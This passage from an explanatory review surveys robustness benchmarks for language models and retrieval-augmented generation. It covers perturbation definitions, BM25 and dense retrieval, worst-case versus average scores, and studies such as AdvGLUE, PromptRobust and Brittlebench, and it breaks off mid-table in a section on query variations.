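# Robustness benchmarks for language models and worst-case sensitivity in retrieval

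## What counts as a perturbation, and how does a retrieval system work?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. Researchers compare models using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs, each with a right answer, and a rule for scoring a model's outputs. A robustness benchmark also tests the model on altered versions of these inputs. The alterations, such as a misspelt word, a rephrased question or an irrelevant sentence at the end, should not change the right answer. If a model answers 80% of the original questions correctly and 71% of the altered ones, its accuracy has fallen by nine percentage points.

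Many language models now use a search component, which fetches passages from a document collection for the model to read before answering. An altered question can then cause errors in two ways. The model may misread the question, or the search may return the wrong passages, so that the model answers from bad material even if it understands the question.

### Changes that should not matter

Any such change is a perturbation, and all the changes a test allows for a given input make up its perturbation set. Some sets are small enough to list. For example, swapping one pair of neighbouring characters in a forty-character question produces at most 39 variants. Other sets, such as all rewordings with the same meaning, can't be listed in full. A perturbation is benign if ordinary users make that kind of change and the tester chose it without regard to the harm it does.

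*On Robustness of Neural Semantic Parsers* (2021), which studies programs that turn sentences into formal commands, gives a formal definition. For a sentence $x$ with correct output $y$, the set of perturbations contains every meaning-preserving change to $x$ for which $y$ is still the correct output. The condition on $y$ is essential because changing a sentence can change its correct answer. If "When did the ferry start running?" becomes "When did the ferry stop running?", a model should give a new answer.

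*Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) points out that preserving the answer is slightly different from preserving the meaning. A distracting sentence added to a passage changes what the passage means but can leave the answer to the question unchanged. The survey also cites evidence that, for several existing techniques, a significant portion of the altered examples either had a new right answer or left human raters in disagreement about it. Part of a measured drop in performance may therefore be due to invalid test examples. A few of these have little effect on an average, but they are a much bigger problem in a search for the single most harmful variant, because the search will tend to select an invalid one.

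### One query, from question to answer

The standard name for a language model with a search component is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, after Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Suppose a user asks such a system, "When did the Harwick ferry start running?" (Harwick is an invented town.)

Before taking any questions, Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. A neural network called an encoder then turned each passage into a list of numbers, called a vector or embedding. Their retriever came from *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020), and its vectors have 768 numbers each. Training moves a question's vector closer to the vectors of passages that answer it and further from the rest.

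When the question comes in, a second encoder turns it into a vector of the same length. The system then computes a similarity score for each passage, the dot product of the two vectors:

$$\text{sim}(q,p) = E_Q(q)^\top E_P(p)$$

The retrieval system ranks the passages by this score and keeps the top k. Karpukhin and colleagues intended k to be between 20 and 100, while Lewis and colleagues trained with 5 or 10. Some systems use a slower, more accurate model to reorder a short list of the top-ranked passages before choosing the final k. The language model then receives the question and the k passages and writes an answer.

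The language model never sees the passage ranked k+1, but it can still answer correctly if that passage is the one containing the answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, Lewis and colleagues found that their system answered 11.8% of questions correctly when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, because the model had learned some facts in training.

### Dense retrieval and keyword retrieval

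A retriever that works with vectors in this way is a dense retriever. The older approach matches words, and its usual representative is a formula named BM25. For a query $q$ and a document $D$,

$$\text{BM25}(q,D)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

$f(t,D)$ is the number of times the query word $t$ occurs in the document, and $\text{IDF}(t)$ is a weight that grows as the word gets rarer in the collection. The fraction rises with each occurrence but levels off, so repeating a word a hundred times adds little to the score. Comparing the document's length $|D|$ with the average length avgdl keeps long documents from ranking higher merely because they contain more words. The constants $k_1$ and $b$ control these two effects.

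Word matching fails when the question and the answer use different words. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, where the useful passage uses the word "villain". A dense retriever can place the two phrases close together. On Natural Questions, their dense retriever put a passage with the answer in the top 20 for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. BM25 did better on another question set, SQuAD, by 68.8% to 63.2%, probably because the annotators wrote their questions while looking at the passage and reused its words.

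The two methods also react differently to a typo. If the user types "fery", BM25 finds no document with that word, so the word contributes nothing to the scores, and the contributions of "Harwick" and "running" are unchanged. A dense encoder encodes the query as a whole, so one changed letter can move the entire vector and change the score of every passage in the collection.

Dense retrieval has not replaced the older method, BM25. *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) tested ten retrieval systems on 18 datasets for which they had received no special training, and BM25 held up well against dense models that beat it on the kind of data they were trained on. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran complete RAG systems on a simulated company archive of 511,959 documents. BM25 scored 50.5 out of 100 and dense retrieval scored 29.9. The embedding model had only 0.6 billion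 parameters, however, and a larger one might have narrowed the gap.

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from how they set up the comparison. *SAGE* (2026) found that BM25 outperformed dense retrievers, whereas an earlier benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, found the reverse. *SAGE* attributes the difference to BrowseComp-Plus giving the dense model only the first 4,096 tokens (word fragments) of each document, which helps when the answers are near the top. The better retriever also varies by query. In code search, *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) found that dense retrieval does better overall, but BM25 does strictly better on 21% to 24% of queries, and none of the classifiers it tested could identify those queries from the query alone. Because results depend on the retriever, a claim that retrieval is robust or fragile needs to specify which one was tested.

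How often the system searches also has to be specified. *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) distinguishes the fixed pipeline above, with one query and one ranking, from systems in which the language model decides what to search for and whether to search again. The choice of retriever may matter less when the system searches repeatedly. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026), for example, reports that GPT-5.2 reached 70.5% accuracy on hard research questions with well-configured BM25 as its only retriever. Such a system can search again after a bad first ranking, so a failure rate measured on the one-pass pipeline may not apply to it.

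### Three passages and a cut-off

The cut at k turns small changes into large ones. In a simple example, each vector has only two numbers and can be drawn as an arrow of length one, so the similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. The Harwick query points along 0°, and the system passes on the top two of three passages. Passage A, a general page about the harbour, is at +10°. Passage B, which gives the date the ferry started, is at +30°. Passage C, about a ferry in another town, is at −31°.

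| Passage | Score, original query | Query turned 1° towards C | Query turned 20° away from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (harbour) | 0.985 | 0.982 | 0.985 |
| B (the answer) | 0.866 | 0.857 | 0.985 |
| C (wrong ferry) | 0.857 | 0.866 | 0.629 |
| Passed on | A and B | A and C | A and B |

Rotating the query vector by one degree changes no score by more than 0.01, but the language model no longer receives the only passage with the answer. Rotating it by twenty degrees in the other direction does no harm. The size of a perturbation is therefore a poor guide to its effect unless we also know its direction.

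The gap in score between the last passage retrieved and the first one left out gives some protection. If all vectors have length one and the gap is $g$, the query vector must move by at least $g/2$ before the two passages can trade places. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) uses a gap of 0.2 as roughly typical of current models. With that gap, the query vector would have to move by at least 0.1, or about six degrees, a much larger margin than in the toy example.

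Wide gaps have a price, though. Write the gap as $2\gamma$. Weller and colleagues prove that a retriever with $d$-dimensional vectors can return every possible set of k documents out of $n$ with that gap only if

$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d$$

For a million documents, k = 1,000 and a gap of 0.2, this requires at least 3,296 dimensions, while the largest embeddings in research have around 4,096. Real users don't ask for every possible set, so the theorem doesn't show that any particular query is sensitive to small changes. But even simple questions can expose the limit. Using questions such as "who likes apples?", Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a dataset in which the relevant documents form every possible pair. According to *Latent Terms* (2026), BM25 finds over 94% of the relevant documents there, while models with a single vector per text perform very poorly.

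### Average, sampled worst case, worst case

Suppose $s(x')$ is a system's score on a variant $x'$ of the input $x$, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let $S(x)$ be the perturbation set and $P$ a probability distribution over it, such as "pick one of the allowed typos at random". Average-case robustness is the performance to expect from a random draw:

$$\text{Average}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim P}\,[\,s(x')\,]$$

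A tester who tries $m$ variants and reports the lowest score has measured the sampled worst case:

$$\text{Sampled}_m(x)=\min\{s(x'_1),\dots,s(x'_m)\}$$

Worst-case robustness is the lowest score anywhere in the set:

$$\text{Worst}(x)=\min_{x'\in S(x)} s(x')$$

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) write the first and the last in terms of loss in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*. Higher loss is worse, so their worst case is a maximum (strictly, a supremum) instead of a minimum.

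The worst case can never exceed the sampled worst case, because the sampled worst case is the minimum over only some of the variants in the set. Trying more variants can lower the sampled figure or leave it unchanged. The sampled worst case is therefore an overestimate unless the tester has tried one of the most harmful variants, in which case it is exact. The same is true of the result of an attack, since an attack also tries a finite number of inputs.

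If a system correctly answers 990 of a question's 1,000 equally likely variants, its average-case robustness is 0.99 and its worst-case robustness is 0. Ten random tries will most likely find no failure. The average is still useful. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) compares an input whose neighbours a classifier gets right 99% of the time with one whose neighbours it gets right 1% of the time. A worst-case test marks both inputs as failures, but a user would rarely encounter a failure near the first and would almost always encounter one near the second.

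Benchmarks combine results from many questions into one score, and a worst-case score can depend on whether the benchmark averages over questions before or after taking the worst case. For example, a model might be tested on two questions, each reworded in two styles, with each style causing it to get a different question wrong. Accuracy is 50% under either style, so the worst style's score is 50%. But the model gets each question wrong in one style, so taking each question's worst case first and then averaging gives 0%.

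### Gradients and access

A gradient is the derivative of a quantity with respect to many inputs at once. It gives the direction in which a tiny change to the inputs raises the quantity fastest, and how fast. In the toy example, the quantity is C's score minus B's score, and its gradient with respect to the query vector is the vector of C minus the vector of B. Anyone who can compute it knows which way to push the query vector without trying directions at random. Text is harder to perturb this way because words are discrete, as Wang and colleagues also note in their 2021 survey, so a word like "ferry" can't be changed by a tiny amount. Gradient-based attacks therefore use the gradient to pick out promising replacements.

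Computing the gradient requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights. With black-box access, an attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs. *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that black-box attackers usually send many queries, collect the rankings, and train their own model to imitate them. They then compute gradients on the imitation and hope that the resulting input also works on the original. This transfer may fail, so a failed black-box attack is weak evidence that a system is safe.

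### What the scores measure

Accuracy drop is accuracy on the original inputs minus accuracy on the perturbed ones. Liu and colleagues define a retrieval model as robust if the change in its average performance stays below a chosen threshold. Gains and losses can cancel in both measures. If a rewording causes ten new errors and corrects ten old ones, the accuracy drop is zero.

Recall at k is the share of the relevant passages that make it into the top k. With one relevant passage per question, each question scores 1 or 0. Karpukhin and colleagues use a close relative, top-k accuracy, which is the fraction of questions for which at least one of the k passages contains the answer. Neither measure takes any notice of the order within the top k, and Thakur and colleagues chose nDCG@10 for their benchmark partly for that reason. *LaPraDoR* (2022) spells out the formula:

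$$\text{DCG@}10=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \text{nDCG@}10=\frac{\text{DCG@}10}{\text{IDCG@}10}$$

where $r_i$ is 1 if the passage in place $i$ is relevant and 0 if it isn't, and IDCG@10 is the highest DCG@10 that any ordering could reach. A single relevant passage earns 1.00 in first place, 0.63 in second, 0.39 in fifth, 0.36 in sixth and nothing below tenth. In a RAG system that passes on five passages, a slip from fifth place to sixth removes the answer from the language model's view. Recall at 5 falls from 1 to 0, while nDCG@10 falls by 0.03.

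Attack success rate is the share of queries on which an attack reaches its stated goal, so a higher rate means a less robust system. The goal may be to raise a chosen document a few places in the ranking or to get it into the top k results. In *Prompt Perturbation in Retrieval-Augmented Generation based Large Language Models* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an attack succeeds only if a chosen wrong passage enters the top k and the correct passage drops out. A 60% success rate on that goal would be more serious than a 90% rate on raising a document a few places.

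## What do the standard robustness benchmarks for language models measure?

The meaning of a robustness score depends on how the tester chose the perturbations. The easiest method is to apply a fixed rule or random noise. For example, a program might swap two letters in every tenth word without consulting the model under test. A score on such variants estimates average-case robustness for that one rule. Testers can also have another language model paraphrase each question, which produces wordings that no simple rule would, though they all reflect that model's typical phrasing. People can write test items by hand to probe a weakness they suspect, but this is slow. Or a program can try many edits on a model and keep the most damaging ones, which gives the worst case among the edits it tried.

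Some standard benchmarks make only random changes, but many mix methods. Two of the best known, AdvGLUE and PromptBench, rely heavily on adversarial search.

### Tests written from rules

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method adapted from software testing. The tester draws up a matrix of linguistic capabilities, such as handling negation, and three types of test, which *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes. A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with obvious answers, such as "The crossing was not pleasant" for a program that labels reviews as positive or negative. An invariance test checks that the prediction stays the same after a change that should not affect the label, such as replacing the town name Harwick with another. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the label in a known direction. Only invariance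 tests measure robustness to perturbations, because a perturbation leaves the right answer unchanged.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried CheckList on three tasks and found critical failures in both commercial and leading research models. One company's team found new bugs in a sentiment model that it had already tested extensively. In a second user study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs. CheckList is good at finding bugs, but it doesn't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use, because testers choose which tests to write. It can also miss failures that nobody thought to test for.

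*TextFlint* (2021) packaged many such tests as software. The toolkit offers transformations for any task, transformations for particular tasks, adversarial attacks and "subpopulations", which are subsets of the original data that share some feature. Performance dropped significantly for almost all the models evaluated. But the toolkit combines rule-based changes, edits found by search and unaltered data, so a TextFlint result means little without a list of the components used.

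### Searching for damaging edits

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced AdvGLUE, a benchmark built from five tasks in GLUE, an established set of language-understanding tests. One task is to decide whether a review is positive, and another is to decide whether two questions ask the same thing. The benchmark draws on 14 methods: five alter words, three restructure sentences, two append distracting text, and four supply examples from people or expert-written templates.

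A typical word-level attack ranks the words in a sentence by their importance to the model's prediction, then replaces the most important ones with typos or near-synonyms to change that prediction. Most of these attacks are black-box, but two of the 14 methods use white-box access.

Wang and colleagues ran their search against BERT, RoBERTa and a combination of several RoBERTa models, all from the 2018–2019 generation. They kept an edited sentence only if it fooled all three, and they discarded word-level edits that changed more than 15% of the words. Five people then labelled each remaining example, and at least four had to choose the original label.

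Filtering removed most of the examples. On the sentiment task, the attacks succeeded on an average of 63% of sentences before filtering and 6% after it. The paper's abstract says that around 90% of the generated examples changed the meaning or misled human readers. However, the detailed breakdown shows that 60% to 80% of the examples were removed because they failed to transfer between the three models or changed too many words. Human readers then rejected between half and 70% of the remainder. The share of invalid examples among those that people never saw is unknown.

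AdvGLUE was hard for the models of 2021. ELECTRA's average score fell from 93.2 on GLUE to 41.7 on AdvGLUE. DeBERTa, which did best on AdvGLUE, fell from 92.7 to 60.9, and BERT did worse than random guessing. Perturbations don't account for the whole difference, because AdvGLUE also includes human-written examples that have no counterpart in GLUE, and some of them are very difficult. DeBERTa scored 75% on the typo examples but only 23% on a set that people had written over several rounds to defeat increasingly strong models.

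Zhu, Wang and colleagues attacked the instruction instead of the question in *PromptRobust* (2023). They first named their benchmark PromptBench, and the survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) uses that name. *PromptBench* (2023) is now the title of a broader software library from some of the same researchers.

In PromptRobust, an input consists of an instruction $P$, such as "Classify this review as positive or negative", and a sample $x$, such as the review itself. The same instruction serves a whole dataset $\mathcal{D}$, so one bad edit can spoil many answers. The attack looks for the edit $\delta$ in the perturbation set $\mathcal{C}$ that maximises the total loss of the model $f$:

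$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{C}}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\mathcal{L}\big[f([P+\delta,x]),\,y\big]$$

This finds one edit that is bad for the dataset as a whole. A different edit might be worse for any single question.

Zhu and colleagues used seven black-box attacks. Two introduce typos, two replace words with similar ones, and two append irrelevant text. The seventh translates instructions written in six other languages into English, to imitate the phrasing of non-native speakers. They measured the performance drop rate, which is the loss as a share of the original score, so a fall from 80% to 60% is a drop rate of 25%. Word replacement did the most damage, with average drop rates of 31% and 33% for the two attacks, though the paper's introduction gives 39%. The drop rates were 22% for translated instructions, 21% and 17% for typos, and about 12% for appended text.

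Performance drops varied far more across models than across attacks. Vicuna-13B lost 69% of its performance and Llama 2 13B lost 51%, while ChatGPT lost 18% and UL2, an older model from Google, lost 8%.

Zhu and colleagues say they aimed to imitate plausible user errors, and at least 85% of the people they asked found the altered instructions acceptable. The edits are still adversarial, because a user might make the same typo but wouldn't choose the word where it does the most harm. The attacks are also weaker than they could be. Zhu and colleagues note that white-box attacks, which they leave for future work, might find more damaging instructions.

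### Old test sets and new models

AdvGLUE is a fixed set of examples that Wang and colleagues found by searching with BERT and RoBERTa. Testing a newer model on it doesn't involve searching for that model's own weak points. Suppose a question has 1,000 allowed variants, and the search finds one that the old model gets wrong and adds it to the benchmark. A newer model may answer that variant correctly but fail on five others that the old model got right. It then gets full marks on the question, although its worst-case score is zero. Hiding the test set, as Wang and colleagues do, prevents models from memorising it but doesn't solve this problem.

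PromptRobust shows how much it can matter whether an attack was built against the model being tested. Searching for attacks against GPT-4 was too expensive, so Zhu and colleagues tested it with the instructions they had built against ChatGPT. GPT-4's performance dropped only 8%, and they caution that the reason may be weak transfer rather than real robustness. Their other results support that reading. The strongest word-replacement attack reduced performance by an average of 33% on the models it searched against. The instructions it produced against ChatGPT reduced performance by 8% on UL2 and 5% on T5, another older Google model. The standard deviations were mostly larger than the averages, and some transferred instructions improved the second model's performance.

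The AdvGLUE examples transfer better. ELECTRA played no part in the search and still scored lower than RoBERTa, partly because the filter kept only edits that fooled all three of the original models. The filter also discarded every edit that fooled just one model, however badly. The benchmark therefore leaves out some of the damaging edits that the search found, even for BERT and RoBERTa, although Wang and colleagues call their test conditions "approximately worst-case". For any later model, the benchmark is a small sample of variants chosen without testing that model.

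### How much of a score depends on the wording

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, returned to rules and paraphrases and applied them to much newer models. They perturbed existing benchmarks in 15 ways, which fall into four groups:

- Word manipulation covers typos, dropped function words such as "of", merged words, split words and two kinds of extra spacing.
- Prompt padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text.
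- Prompt augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing uses GPT-4o to change the vocabulary, the grammar or both.

The main experiments used six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. The commercial models were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning). The open-weight models were Qwen3 at 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion, and Llama 3.3 at 70 billion. Newer models have since superseded all of them.

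Romanou and colleagues count a perturbation as preserving the meaning if the expected answer stays the same and the question loses no information needed to answer it. They had GPT-5 check 2,400 examples of the four riskiest changes: typos, dropped function words, merged words and split words. All but five passed (about 99.8%), and the failures came from edits to critical words, such as a split in the phrase "greater than". Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and GPT-5 agreed with them 94% of the time.

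The central idea is to divide the variation in a model's results into two parts. Some questions are harder than others, and some questions get different answers depending on how they look. Let $Y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ the question and $P$ the form in which the model receives it. Then

$$\text{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\text{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y\mid D]\big)}_{\text{item difficulty}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\text{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\big]}_{\text{prompt sensitivity}}$$

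A small invented example shows how this works. A model answers four questions in four forms each:

| Question | Original | Typos | Padding | Paraphrase | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 50% | 50% | 75% | |

Item difficulty is the variance of the four means, which is 0.141. Prompt sensitivity is the average of the variances within each row. The entries for questions 1 and 4 never change, so their variance is zero. Questions 2 and 3 each have a variance of 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.188, so the average over all four rows is 0.094. The two parts add up to 0.234, the variance of all sixteen entries. Romanou and colleagues define brittleness as the share of this total due to prompt sensitivity, which here is 0.094 / 0.234, or 40%.

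That share is easy to mistake for the share of answers that change. In the example, brittleness is 40%, but only two of the twelve answers to perturbed questions differ from the original ones. Rare failures also add little variance. A question that the model gets wrong in one form out of 1,000 has a variance of about 0.001, while the maximum is 0.25.

Romanou and colleagues found that prompt sensitivity accounts for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. They treat these shares as upper bounds because each model answered each version of a question only once, and a model can give different answers to identical text. The shares also depend on the choice of perturbations, and a harsher set would raise them.

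The "drop" that Romanou and colleagues report is a different measure. For each group, they subtract the accuracy under the worst perturbation type from the original accuracy. In the example above, the worst type leaves an accuracy of 50%, so the drop is 25 points. If we instead score each question on its worst form, only question 1 is still correct, so accuracy is 25% and the drop is 50 points. Brittlebench doesn't report this figure, unlike RobustAlpacaEval, which scores the worst paraphrase of each query.

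The table gives Brittlebench's drops for six of the eight models, in percentage points and averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Model | Original accuracy | Word manipulation | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
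| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The paper's headline figure, an average drop of up to about 21%, is the 21.6 percentage points that Llama 3.1 8B lost when quotation marks surrounded the text, which roughly halved its accuracy to 21.9%. When the prompt also contained a few solved examples, its accuracy with the quotation marks was 10.7%, well below chance for questions with four or five options. The scoring program only accepts answers inside a particular tag, so part of this loss probably comes from wrongly formatted answers.

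Word manipulation hurt every model, including the commercial ones. Paraphrasing did little harm except to GPT-5, and it improved the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B. This doesn't necessarily mean that models cope well with human rewording. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's paraphrases may be easier to read than the originals because they standardise the language.

Accuracy drops can be much larger outside multiple-choice tests. On HumanEval, a test of code writing, word manipulation cut Qwen3 32B's accuracy from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models copied split words from the question into their code, which then wouldn't run. Combining perturbations also increased the losses. Pairs lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy on MMLU by up to about 45%, and the result depended on their order. Step-by-step reasoning gave little protection, reducing Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from word-level noise from 2.79 to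 2.38 points.

Perturbations also change how models rank against each other. Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open-weight models on each task before and after each perturbation, and the ranking changed in 63% of cases. Quotation marks and line breaks affected the ranking most. A change can be as small as two neighbouring models trading places, and some of these models had similar scores to begin with. The 63% is therefore a good reason to distrust narrow leads on a leaderboard, but it doesn't mean that large differences between models usually disappear.

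### What counts as a typo

Several recent studies focus on typos. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote a program, MulTypo, that imitates typing mistakes in 12 languages. It replaces a letter with a neighbour on that language's keyboard, adds a letter, drops one, or swaps two typed with different hands. It puts more errors in long words and leaves numbers alone so that the right answer to a maths problem doesn't change. When people judged 15 English sentences from each method, they rated an average of 10 of MulTypo's as natural, compared with fewer than 5 from a program that ignored keyboard layout.

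Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families on text with typos equal to 10%, 40% and 70% of the number of words. The effect varied widely by task. At the 10% level, the Qwen models were almost as good as before at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but their scores on Belebele, a reading test, fell from over 50 to around 45. Their accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from about 40% with clean text to about 27% at the highest typo level. The models also coped better with MulTypo's human-like typos than with random ones, possibly because their training text contained similar mistakes. Tests that use random letter noise may therefore overstate the harm from real typos.

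*LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) altered 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in each question by introducing a typo, doubling a letter or removing a letter. It tested 12 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Typos lowered accuracy on MMLU steadily as the noise level rose, with the largest loss, 10.6%, in Phi-3.5-mini. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, showed no clear trend, and on another benchmark two small Gemma models did slightly better with typos than without. Repeating the MMLU test with different random typos gave standard deviations of roughly 0.5 to 1, so differences of less than a point mean little.

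Kodavali and Singh also changed the answer choices. The largest losses came when they replaced the correct option with "None of these", which then became the correct choice. This changes both the question and its answer, so the result doesn't measure robustness to a perturbation.

They found no clear link between a model's size and its robustness. However, *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models consistently did better than smaller ones in the same family under much heavier character noise.

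All these studies report the effect of "typos", but they don't mean the same thing by it:

| Study | Number of typos | Placement |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, AdvGLUE | At most 15% of words | On the words that matter most to the attacked model |
| Romanou and colleagues, Brittlebench | Each word has a 50% chance | Random |
| Zhao and colleagues, MulTypo | 10%, 40% or 70% of the number of words | Random, but modelled on human typing |
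| Kodavali and Singh, LANTERN | 10%, 30% or 50% of words | Random |

Tran (2026) argues in *perturber* that such differences make robustness scores from separate studies hard to compare. Each team writes its own perturbation code, so two results for "typos" may describe different edits. Tran's remedy is a shared catalogue of 68 perturbations in 11 families, each with a fixed definition. The rule-based perturbations always return the same altered text when given the same text, settings and random seed.

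Tests that share a catalogue can still differ on what counts as the same meaning. Tran used a language model to compare original and altered texts, and it rated 74% of the word-level changes as preserving the meaning. Brittlebench's corresponding figure was 99.8%. Tran's test used only six source texts, which may explain some of the difference, but the two judges also applied different criteria. Brittlebench's judge checked whether the question still had the same answer, which is more lenient than requiring the same meaning.

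Headline numbers can vary even within a single study. Tran quotes an earlier version of Brittlebench as reporting losses of up to 12%, while the October 2026 version gives 21%. In the later version, Llama 3.1 8B drops 21.6 points in the worst of four groups and 11.5 points on average across them, so reporting the worst group instead of the average can nearly double the figure.

Tran also gives an example in which average accuracy hides almost all of a perturbation's effect. The perturbation replaces words with others that people often confuse, such as "their" with "there". Average accuracy barely changed for any model tested, even though around fifty of each model's answers changed.

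### No retriever in the test

None of these benchmarks tests a retriever. AdvGLUE comes closest with a task in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, but the benchmark supplies the sentence. PromptRobust and the MulTypo study include reading comprehension, where the passage also comes with the question. Brittlebench uses multiple-choice questions, code writing and maths problems, while LANTERN uses multiple-choice questions and instruction-following tasks. Testers could apply CheckList, TextFlint or perturber to search queries, but the published evaluations of these tools don't include a search system.

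In all these tests, then, a misspelt question never costs the model its source material, and the scores contain no information about failed searches.

Brittlebench includes one measurement relevant to retrieval. To check that their edits preserved the meaning, Romanou and colleagues embedded the original and altered questions with a Qwen3 model. The average cosine similarity, excluding paraphrases, was 0.962, which they took as a sign that little had changed. But for vectors of length one, that similarity corresponds to a turn of about 16 degrees and a distance of 0.28. A movement of just 0.1 can be enough to reorder two passages at the score gap Weller and colleagues used as typical, though the effect depends on the direction of the movement, which the similarity score doesn't record.

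## How are retrieval systems tested with altered queries and documents?

The first tests of retrievers with altered queries compared only the ranked results for the original and altered versions of a query, without having a language model write an answer. Newer benchmarks also test how altered queries affect the final answer, and one of them alters the documents as well.

### Typos and other query variations

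In *Dealing with Typos for BERT-based Passage Retrieval and Ranking*, Zhuang and Zuccon (2021) automatically added typos to queries and found that search systems built on BERT did much worse on them. Their next paper on the subject, *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching* (2022), traced the problem to how BERT splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common word like "ferry" may be a single piece, but "fery" could break into fragments unrelated to the word's meaning. CharacterBERT builds up each word from its letters instead, so one wrong letter should do less harm.

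Training can also help retrievers handle misspelt queries. *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval* (Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues, 2023) compares its method with several earlier ones. Zhuang and Zuccon's 2021 method trains the retriever on correct and misspelt queries together. Self-teaching, from the 2022 paper, also trains the retriever to spread its scores over the passages in the same way for both versions of a query. *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas, 2022) added a separate training objective for the misspelt queries.

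A retriever trained on typos generated by one program may do well on a test that uses the same program but worse on the mistakes people actually make. DL-Typo, which Zhuang and Zuccon released with their 2022 paper, can test this because it consists of 60 misspelt queries from real users. The sample is small, so if a system succeeded on half the queries, the 95% margin of error would be about 13 percentage points.

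Queries for the same information can differ in more ways than typos. Penha, Câmara and Hauff (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators*, used programs to produce a wider range of variations. The table applies five of them to the Harwick question and adds what the BM25 formula implies for each.

| Variation | Example | Effect on BM25 |
|---|---|---|
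| Misspelling | When did the Harwick fery start running? | Loses the match on "ferry" |
| Reordering | When did the ferry Harwick start running? | None, because BM25 ignores word order |
| Synonym | When did the Harwick ferry begin running? | Looks for "begin" instead of "start" |
| Paraphrase | When did ferry service in Harwick begin? | Keeps some matches and loses others |
| Keyword style | harwick ferry start running | Very small, because common words carry little weight |

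A dense retriever may react to all five variations, since any of them can move the query vector. Later work on retrievers built from large language models reuses them. Tests with these variations estimate average-case robustness, as rule-based tests of language models do.

### Four retrievers and five kinds of change

Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, applied this approach to complete RAG systems. They took 1,496 questions from Natural Questions, 1,494 from HotpotQA (which require facts from more than one passage), and 378 from BioASQ (a biomedical set). They made five variants of each question for each type of change.

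GPT-4o wrote three of the types by making the question more formal, adding redundant information or making it ambiguous. In the redundant version of a question about the date of the Cannes film festival, for example, the user also explains what the festival is and who attends it. The other two types add random typos to 10% or 25% of the words by replacing letters with their neighbours on the keyboard.

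The study covers two dense retrievers, BGE and Contriever, and two versions of BM25, one of which searches titles separately. Pairing each of the four with each of three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters gave twelve systems. The table shows recall at 5, in per cent, for BGE and the simpler BM25, averaged over all variants.

| Questions | Retriever | Original | Redundant | Formal | Ambiguous | 10% typos | 25% typos |
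|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | BGE | 71.8 | 66.9 | 69.3 | 64.5 | 62.9 | 47.8 |
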